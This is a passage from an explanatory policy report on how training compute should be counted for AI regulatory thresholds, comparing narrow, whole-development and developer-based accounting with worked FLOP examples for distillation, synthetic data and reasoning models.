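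Rollouts cause the opposite difficulty. They depend on the state of the model that produces them, so they count toward that model's total, but other models can also learn from them. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reports experiments that trained student models on answers left over from a teacher model's reinforcement learning. One mathematics teacher model had already produced 239,592 answers, so the researchers did not have to generate 96,000 new ones. In AlphaGo Zero, what depended on the model's state also lacked reuse value, but these are separate properties, and a regulator adopting the test would have to choose between them. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the questions that need more work.

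### The recital and the incentive to redesign

Erben and colleagues advise leaving out synthetic data generation that yields reusable data, even though Recital 111 of the AI Act, which their study was meant to help implement, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in the cumulative total. They acknowledge this and say that it tempers their recommendation. The European Commission had expert input from the same project but did not follow them on this point. It did adopt other parts of a narrow count, such as leaving out exploratory research.

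Erben and colleagues also warn that any definition creates an incentive for designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting", and they expect that regulators will have to revisit the term often. Their own definition could be circumvented this way. The teacher in the example above could generate two trillion tokens of text instead of labelling that many, using about the same 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and none of that compute would count toward the student.

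Reinforcement learning could reduce counted compute by more. Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to spend another 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.12 × 10^25. The developer could run the reinforcement learning on a copy that it never releases, collect the copy's best answers, and fine-tune the original on 50 billion tokens of them, which takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the answers count as reusable synthetic data, the released model's total is 7.23 × 10^24, even if it has gained most of the copy's skill.

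For such cases, Erben and colleagues rely on checks other than the compute count. A regulator could investigate a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and the Commission could then use its power to designate models below the threshold.

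## The case for counting all computation used in development

A developer can lower its total by running reinforcement learning on a copy of the model and using the results as training data for the original. Supporters of a whole-development count would prevent this by including the copy's training, along with all other computation used to produce the finished model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) set out the main version of this approach in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They wrote it partly in response to a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the only public guidance they knew of. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules and funds the other two through fellowships.

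### The seven principles

Casper and colleagues define a developer as "the entity undertaking the process of creating an AI model", and they treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They define development as "the process of curating data, training models, creating scaffolding, and testing AI systems", which excludes staff labour, operations and hardware purchases.

Their first principle is to count all the compute and technical costs that the developer expends on developing the model. An operation counts even if the model didn't strictly need it. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, produces many multiplications by zero, and these count because the chips perform them. Work also counts if it took place outside the main training run or left nothing in the final weights, which includes dataset curation, training teacher models,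 evaluations and rejected versions.

That is the February 2025 version. A July revision limited the principle to costs that feed into the final AI system, but kept the objection to leaving out discarded versions of the system. These two positions are hard to combine, because a discarded version usually contributes only knowledge to the final system.

Casper and colleagues count the compute used to train teacher models, which the European Commission lets developers leave out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, reported direct development costs of under $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model it had used to improve V3 by distillation.

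How much of a teacher model's compute counts depends on who made the model. A developer that trains its own teacher counts the compute used both to train it and to generate its answers. If the developer pays to query another company's closed model, it estimates the compute used for those queries. It doesn't appear to have to count the compute used to train that model, because the count covers only compute from the developer's own "activities, purchases, and partnerships". If it runs another developer's open-weight teacher on its own chips, it counts the compute used to run the model but not to train it.

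Data follows the same pattern. Running an 8-billion-parameter model over 12 trillion tokens to select useful text would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which adds less than 3% to the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. Generating ten trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model would more than double the total. Downloading a free dataset that someone else has filtered or generated adds nothing to it.

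The second principle exempts free, open resources because developers often can't find out how much compute went into them and anyone can already use them. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. The developer could still avoid the count by waiting seven months before continuing.

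The third principle exempts work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from the data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for national-security risks. Work that also makes the model more capable still counts, so a filter that removes abusive and low-quality text in one pass would not be exempt. Erben and colleagues would give no such exemption.

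Under two further principles, developers may estimate what they can't measure, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset, and they must produce an itemised report that auditors can check, with a reason for every estimate and exemption. Casper and colleagues also rely on this report for borderline cases, such as basic research that later helps a particular model.

One proposal is to set separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the duties. Generating training data with a model uses a lot of compute but is cheaper than paying people to write it, so a developer facing only one threshold could avoid it by switching methods. New York's June 2025 bill instead required a model to exceed both thresholds. Cost thresholds are hard to set, though, because any fixed sum buys more computation each year and, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is unclear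 which costs to include. The definition of development also leaves out labour but counts purchases, so data written by employees could count as costing less than the same data from a contractor.

The last principle is to update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

### Why exclusions become loopholes

Casper and colleagues reject three of the Forum's practices: counting only end-to-end training, leaving out discarded versions and leaving out recomputed activations. They think these would let developers "strategically omit substantial portions of their development process". Once legal duties depend on a compute total, developers have a reason to move work into whatever the total leaves out. In *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), Toner and Fist compared this to American banking, where financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000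 and many people and businesses have responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

The Forum's rule on joint training gives developers such a reason. The company in the earlier example could stay below the European threshold by never training its language and image models together. Counting the whole project gives 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not the company trains them together.

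A company could also train four versions of a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, test them and release the best. The Forum would count only the released version's 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would count all four versions, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because choosing among them is part of how the company got a good model.

The argument for counting everything is much weaker for recomputed activations. An exclusion is a loophole only if a developer can move useful work into it, and recomputing activations never makes a model better. Casper and colleagues give no separate reason for including recomputation, but there is a practical one. An estimate based on chip use already includes it, and an auditor might have to take the developer's word for how much to subtract. The argument is much stronger for teacher models and synthetic data, since a developer can move a large part of a project's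 useful work into them.

### Four techniques and four legal remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat the problem as one of legal drafting. They examined the AI Act, the American executive order (then still in force), and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They would lower the threshold for several techniques that save training compute, rather than count everything.

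Fine-tuning would count only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several. This exempts small adaptations, which are common. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. The 15% comes from the scaling law for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. Loss in the Chinchilla data varies by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% drop in loss as the smallest clear improvement. The law relates loss to compute with an exponent of 0.15, so a 2% drop requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, an increase of 14.4%.

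Pistillo and Villalobos's rule creates a sudden jump in the compute counted. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP using another 1.3 × 10^25, none of the fine-tuning counts and the model stays below the American threshold of 10^26. If the fine-tuning uses 1.4 × 10^25, all of it counts and the total is 1.04 × 10^26. Loss is also a poor guide to particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute. California's SB 53 is stricter because it counts later fine-tuning without a minimum.

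Model reuse covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model demonstrates a task to a student that may eventually surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses previously trained models to train a new one faster. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the law to any reused model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher. They would also set a threshold ten times lower for reused models, at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States, because reuse can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. That factor is generous, because it rests partly on students that are much smaller than their teachers and may not be as capable. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5.

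In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. In published experiments, this reduced the compute needed by 20 to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the compute from both stages and lower the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest reductions.

Their last technique is heavy use of compute at run time, for example by having a finished model generate many answers and keep the best. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would count a model as over the threshold if its extra run-time compute is equivalent to enough additional training compute to cross it. On their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would ordinarily use about 10^11 FLOP per request, but would count as a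 10^26 FLOP model if it used 10^14.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which covers the same four techniques, found that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute and none on run-time compute. A threshold that included run-time compute would be hard to apply, because whoever runs the model can choose how much compute it uses, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

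Lowering thresholds in this way requires an estimate of how much each technique saves, and the estimates go out of date as the techniques change. Casper and colleagues avoid these estimates by counting the operations, but then someone has to decide which model each operation belongs to.

### Double counting, missing records and small firms

In the earlier example of five students that share one teacher's labels, a whole-development count adds the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the teacher. If all the teacher's computation is counted for each student, each student's total is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The five totals add up to 3.9 × 10^25, although the company performed only 8.2 × 10^24 operations.

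But a threshold applies to one model at a time, so a regulator has no reason to add the five totals together. Each student learned from the whole teacher and would be no weaker if the other four didn't exist. Dividing the teacher's compute among them would also reward a developer for training students it doesn't need, since doubling the number of students would halve each one's share.

True double counting can occur within the history of a single model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and then used R1 to improve V3, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count the same pre-training twice. Erben and colleagues count a shared base only once when a developer merges models, and the same rule would work here. The count would still exaggerate what a small student model can do. If the teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, even a student with one billion parameters would exceed the European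 threshold.

Missing records are a smaller obstacle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier companies probably track their own compute closely to control costs and plan capacity, and that the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories. A whole-development count needs less sorting than a narrow one. When a developer uses another company's closed model, it can estimate the compute from the price it paid, and regulators can check that spending against invoices. The UltraFeedback dataset, which is hard to trace because it has 17 source models, would be exempt as a free, open resource. Regulators would still depend on developers' reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

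Most small firms could avoid detailed accounting. Renting enough chips to perform 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, so a firm whose entire computing bill was $1 million could not have come near the threshold. The burden would fall on firms closer to the threshold, especially those that experiment heavily before a modest final run.

Research shared by several models is the hardest to assign. If a company uses forty trial runs to produce a recipe for ten models, it could add all forty runs to each model's total or divide them and add four to each, but neither figure describes any one model well. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but they don't work out how.

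### Regulating the developer or the model family

A regulator could count shared computation once for a whole model family. The teacher and five students above would then have a single total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator would have to define where a family ends, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to present its next model as the start of a new family.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes deciding whether the law applies by looking at the company. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The costs of teacher models, failed runs and shared experiments each count once toward that total, and nobody has to assign them to a particular model.

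Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attribution to become harder as AI systems do more of the research. For example, they ask whether a small model should count as above the threshold if it uses a more efficient architecture discovered by a model above the threshold. They think such questions have answers, but they expect American states to choose different ones, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in another. Under their approach, a company would report on all its models at regular intervals, and again when it makes a decision likely to increase capability greatly. It would then not matter legally whether an update amounts to a new model.

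A company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises a more serious problem. Company-based thresholds can miss small developers of powerful models, the report argues, citing DeepSeek, and can catch large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only AI spending would largely avoid catching those large companies, but it would still miss the small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the frontier companies.

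More recent proposals also focus on the company. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the government examine each covered developer's models and safety practices. Developers would also report every quarter on the automation of their AI research. A 2026 article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

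A company-based law can still use a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed design in which training one model with 10^26 FLOP brings the developer's wider activities under the law. What to count would then matter mainly for each developer's largest model. A company that trained a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall under the law however it counted the compute for its student models, but a company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still need to know whether the compute used for experiments and synthetic data counts.

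## The case that no total of operations tracks capability

Whether regulators count only weight updates or the whole of development, they add up operations and give one spent on pre-training the same weight as one spent on reinforcement learning. Some critics think this is a mistake, because a FLOP adds far more capability in some parts of a model's development than in others, and the amount changes from year to year. On this view, no choice of what to count will produce a total that tracks what a model can do.

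### Unequal returns per operation

In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind base this argument mainly on OpenAI's o1. With little extra training, o1 beat GPT-4o by 29 points on GPQA Diamond, and the score on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, rose from 50% to 95%. The writers think the same compute spent on more pre-training would have barely changed the results. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, 10% more compute lowers loss by only about 0.5%.

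DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained even more on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg express such gains as equivalent increases in pre-training compute. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about ten times, within a range of 1 to 100.

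Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and adds a tenth as much reasoning training, 7.2 × 10^23. The sum is 7.9 × 10^24, below the European threshold. If the model then performs as though it had ten times the pre-training, and the reasoning training caused the whole gain, each operation of that training added as much capability as 90 operations of pre-training. But reasoning models also compute for longer before they answer, and Ho and Berg attribute the gain about equally to the two causes. If training alone accounts for a factor of three, the figure falls from 90 to 20.

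On other tasks, reasoning makes almost no difference. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from it, and scores barely changed on GeoBench, which asks a model to guess where a photograph was taken. A regulator worried about hacking and one worried about persuasive writing might therefore need different exchange rates for the same training run.

### From compute to capability to risk

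Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published a broader critique in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, disputes both steps in the reasoning behind a threshold, which are that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is riskier. Doctors can use a threshold for low birth weight because good evidence links the measurement directly to the harm. Cohere, which has a stake in the rules because it develops models, sees no such link for compute.

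The primer challenges the first step by listing ways to improve a model with little or no extra compute, such as removing duplicates from the training data, and by citing tasks on which models get worse as training compute grows. Its best-known comparisons are weaker evidence because they are of model size, not compute. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens.

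*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models at equal compute, which is a fairer test. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with the same number of operations. Across the whole set, though, accuracy still rises with compute.

The second step is less contested, because defenders of thresholds agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Risk also depends on the training data, the setting in which people use the model, and the developer's safety work.

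Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asks what happens to regulation if pre-training stops being the main route to better models. His "pretraining frontier" is the most capability a developer can reach by enlarging pre-training alone, given limited data, chips and energy. He cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of text, while leading models were using about 15 trillion. If companies advance by other methods, more of them can compete, and regulators can no longer find the leaders by watching who assembles the most chips. Caputo proposes that governments also monitor data, run-time compute and new algorithms.

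### Effective compute

Researchers have a measure meant to correct for changing methods. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for how efficiently a developer used them:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute an older reference method would need to reach the same performance. If efficiency multiplies by r each year, a model trained with C operations t years after the reference method has an effective compute of r^t × C. Matching a model that took C operations with the reference method then requires only C / r^t operations.

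If r = 3 and a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a developer needs 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to match it two years later, and about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after four years. The four-year figure is little more than a hundredth of the compute at which the extra European duties begin. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years after the first has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, measured by the original methods.

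The threefold rate is only one of several estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute when the training method stays the same, and b rises as methods and data improve. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each family sharing one training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To gain as much through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as many operations. The result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

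*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects lower figures. One is that across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Another is based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for better hardware. Unadjusted prices fall faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that they fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on several kinds of benchmark, but part of that decline came from cheaper chips and market forces.

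The highest figure in the table below comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). It is a best guess that includes post-training, on which there is little public data. The last column applies each rate to training compute.

| Estimate | Gain per year (range) | FLOP needed after two years to match a 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 1.4 × 10^24 |
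| Price of running open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 (2–50) | 1.0 × 10^23 |

A regulator converting operations into effective compute would have to choose one of these rates, and the choice changes the result by a factor of about 14 over two years.

There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. If efficiency depends on scale in this way, one conversion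 factor can't be right for both a small developer and a large one.

Some of the measured efficiency gain may also come from incomplete counting. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the progress, and larger models helped produce much of that data. When researchers count only the operations used to train a smaller model, the larger model's contribution to its data looks like a gain in efficiency. Counting operations across the whole development process would remove part of this apparent gain, so some of the critics' figures are weaker evidence against that kind of count than others.

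### Stronger models from less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest recent case of a model that beat its predecessor with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Using round figures, Epoch explains that a company that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training by spending the $2 million on the new reasoning methods. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competitive pressure allowed.

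GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. At their average value of k, a developer that kept its training method and only added compute would need about 28 times as many operations to close that gap, but OpenAI closed it with fewer.

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher on the same capability scale with about a fifth as much compute. But comparing two models from rival companies is a poor way to measure the rate of progress, because a fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

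The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 also depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that compute for the final training run doesn't track capability, but weaker evidence that compute for the whole of development doesn't.

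In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models released within eight months, when methods had little time to change. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed as well as that trend predicted or better. Compute seems to predict capability well among models that share a training method, but it is a poor predictor across methods, and a legal threshold has to compare models across methods.

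### Computation at run time

A finished model can also do better without changes to its weights if it computes more for each request. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes 2.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much output in its extended thinking mode.

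Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The developer would report the same 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute whether customers ask for one attempt or a hundred. The method depends on the checking program, which is easier to write for software or mathematics than for essays.

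Tools improve a model in a similar way. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers shows that OpenAI's o3 scores well above its usual level when given tools, with no added training. The essay also cites Claude Code, software that connects Anthropic's Claude models to other programs and makes them much better at coding.

The survey *Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold counts any of this computation. It also reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen use technology that companies already sell, but they are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill.

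Run-time computation is also harder to monitor than training. A cloud provider has few customers who rent thousands of chips for months, and it can check who they are. Run-time use consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by other programs, and inspecting each one intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a cloud provider. These difficulties help explain why laws rely on training compute even though it leaves so much out.

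### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept many of these facts but deny that they defeat the policy. Heim and Koessler agree that Hooker raises real problems, but think she misjudges what a threshold is for. In their view, a threshold selects models for closer study and doesn't have to rank them. Comparing possible metrics, they rate training compute only medium for its correlation with risk, but high for being easy to measure, verifiable by outsiders and hard to game.

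Effective compute correlates better with risk in the same comparison. Heim and Koessler still advise regulators not to use it for now, because it depends on the choice of performance test and on when in development the test is run. Nobody can measure it before training, and checking it may require access to a company's trade secrets.

The filter argument works well for the cases above. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all took far more than 10^25 FLOP, so European law presumes systemic risk for each of them, however their totals rank. The filter fails when a model that deserves scrutiny falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that post-training was unlikely to let models skip generations of compute scaling. The tenfold gain from reasoning methods has made that assumption less safe.

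How much efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it aims at the most advanced models of the day, the gains matter little, because leading developers adopt the better methods and also use more compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the law aims at every model with a particular dangerous ability, a fixed threshold misses more of them each year. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a standard that changes as those models advance.

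Heim and Koessler also see efficiency gains as a reason both for and against lowering the threshold. A lower threshold would keep covering models of the same ability, but it would also place the duties on smaller companies, which efficient methods allow to build such models. Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the figure. Heim and Koessler object to the reference to hardware because cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^25 operations without changing what those operations can produce.

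Recent events support the claim that the developers using the most training compute still tend to lead. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The model topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale. It scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering alone, the Claude model led by 167 to 164.

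Using more training compute doesn't guarantee a leading model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. If regulators use a compute threshold to decide which models to review, flagging a model like this is a less serious error than missing a capable one, because the result is an unnecessary review.

The Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold, but Caputo doubts that this is enough. Officials have too few staff to examine every general-purpose model, so they are likely to focus on those above the threshold. If many more companies can build advanced models, the Commission may not know which to designate.

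*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by training compute and other criteria, and placing each system in the highest tier that any criterion indicates. Training compute would "set a floor, not a ceiling". A large total could move a model into a stricter tier, but a small total could not exempt a model from that tier if it did badly in a test for dangerous abilities.

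Capability tests also have faults, so they can't simply replace compute. Small changes to a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to score below its ability. Combining many benchmarks makes the result steadier but hides differences between skills. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding and worse at identifying where photographs were taken than their overall scores predicted.

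### Testing a weighted total

One possible compromise is to keep counting operations but multiply each kind by its own factor. For pre-training and reinforcement learning, the total would be

F_pre + m × F_RL

where F_pre and F_RL are the operations spent on each, and m = 1 gives the plain sum.

The two totals can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, while model B used 7 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24. The plain sum is 9.5 × 10^24 for A and 9.0 × 10^24 for B, so A is slightly larger. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by m = 20 raises A's total to 1.9 × 10^25 and B's to 4.7 × 10^25, which makes B much larger and puts both models over the European threshold.

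To find out which total predicts capability better, researchers would need separate figures for each kind of computation in many models, along with scores on the same tests at the same run-time budget. They could put each total into the equation that Ho and colleagues used, choose m using some of the models, and compare the predictions for the rest. Testing on the remaining models is essential because a formula with an adjustable factor always fits the data used to set it at least as well as the plain sum does. The best check would use models released after those used to choose m, since a factor that has to change with every generation is of little use in a law.

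Past releases alone may not settle the question. Epoch AI notes that capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date. A high value of m could therefore reflect other improvements that coincided with more reinforcement learning. Controlled experiments would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from those improvements. A developer could give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning, and repeat this with base models of several sizes.

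Too little information is public for either approach. Developers publish little about post-training compute, and even for pre-training, Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families of four models each. The way researchers find models can also bias the result. Epoch AI searches for models above 10^25 FLOP partly by looking for high benchmark scores, so it is more likely to miss large models that perform badly. A test on such a list would make compute look like a better predictor than it is.

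The Commission could ask developers for the itemised figures. It would then need to count how many models each total puts on the wrong side of the threshold, as judged by capability tests that were not used to choose m. Checking the average fit would not be enough, because a threshold only sorts models into two groups.

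## Teacher models and synthetic data

Some of what a model can do comes from compute used on a different model. A student model can learn from a teacher model's soft labels (its probabilities for each possible next token) or from text the teacher generated. Both methods use compute to train the teacher, to run it, and to train the student on its output. These three amounts can differ greatly, and regulators and researchers disagree about which of them belong in the student's total.

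### What soft labels cost

Training a student with N_S parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N_S × D FLOP. To supply soft labels, a teacher with N_T parameters makes a forward pass over the same tokens, which takes 2 × N_T × D. Dividing the teacher's cost by the student's gives

soft-label cost / student's training = N_T / (3 × N_S)

The number of tokens cancels out, so only the sizes of the two models matter. Running a teacher three times as large as the student takes as much compute as training the student, and running one five times as large takes about 1.7 times as much. For sparse models, size means the number of active parameters.

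Training the teacher took 6 × N_T × D_T FLOP, where D_T is the number of tokens in the teacher's own training. This amount doesn't depend on how many tokens the teacher later labels.

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is a student whose teacher has 500 billion parameters, and both train on 12 trillion tokens. Training the teacher takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, producing the soft labels takes 1.2 × 10^25, and training the student takes 7.2 × 10^24. The student's training alone is below the European threshold of 10^25, but adding the soft labels brings the total to 1.92 × 10^25, and adding the teacher's training brings it to 5.5 × 10^25.

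Developers use compute to generate soft labels because these labels carry more information than the text alone. If a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", the text gives one continuation, "Canberra". A teacher model might assign 90% probability to "Canberra" and 7% to "Sydney", so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

### What generated text costs

A teacher that writes text also uses about 2 × N_T FLOP per token, but the developer may not keep everything it writes, and may train on the rest more than once. If the developer keeps a fraction k of the text and goes through it e times, then

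generation cost / student's training on that text = N_T / (3 × k × e × N_S)

In the European Commission's example, 10 of 100 samples are kept, so the kept fraction k is 0.1. If the teacher is five times as large as the student and the student sees each token once, generation takes about 17 times as much compute per kept token as training does.

Processing prompts and grading samples add to the compute. A teacher that rewrites a web page has to process the original first, which roughly doubles the compute if the rewrite is just as long. If a judge model as large as the teacher also processes every sample once, the figure rises from 17 to 33.

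Erben and colleagues point out that the same training example might be the best of ten attempts or the best of a hundred, so the compute used to produce an example isn't fixed. They see this as one more reason to leave generation compute out of the count. That reason is weak when the developer ran the generator, because the developer can log every token, including the rejected ones, but it is much stronger when the developer bought only the finished dataset.

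Rejected samples can also make the training data more accurate than the teacher's individual answers. If a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and the developer asks each question eleven times, the majority answer is right about 75% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors tend to repeat, so the gain would usually be smaller. The student trains on only one answer per question, but the other ten make that answer more reliable. A count limited to the kept text would leave out the compute used to generate them.

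### Two models trained on generated material

Training on the same synthetic text repeatedly reduces how much of it a developer has to generate. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Synthetic text supplied 40% of those tokens, and machine rewrites of web pages another 15%. Microsoft had only about 290 billion unique tokens of each kind, so phi-4 trained on the synthetic text almost 14 times and the rewrites about five times.

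Generating the synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI, which calls the model a relatively extreme case. That is about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If Microsoft had generated new text for every pass over the data, generation would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used for pre-training.

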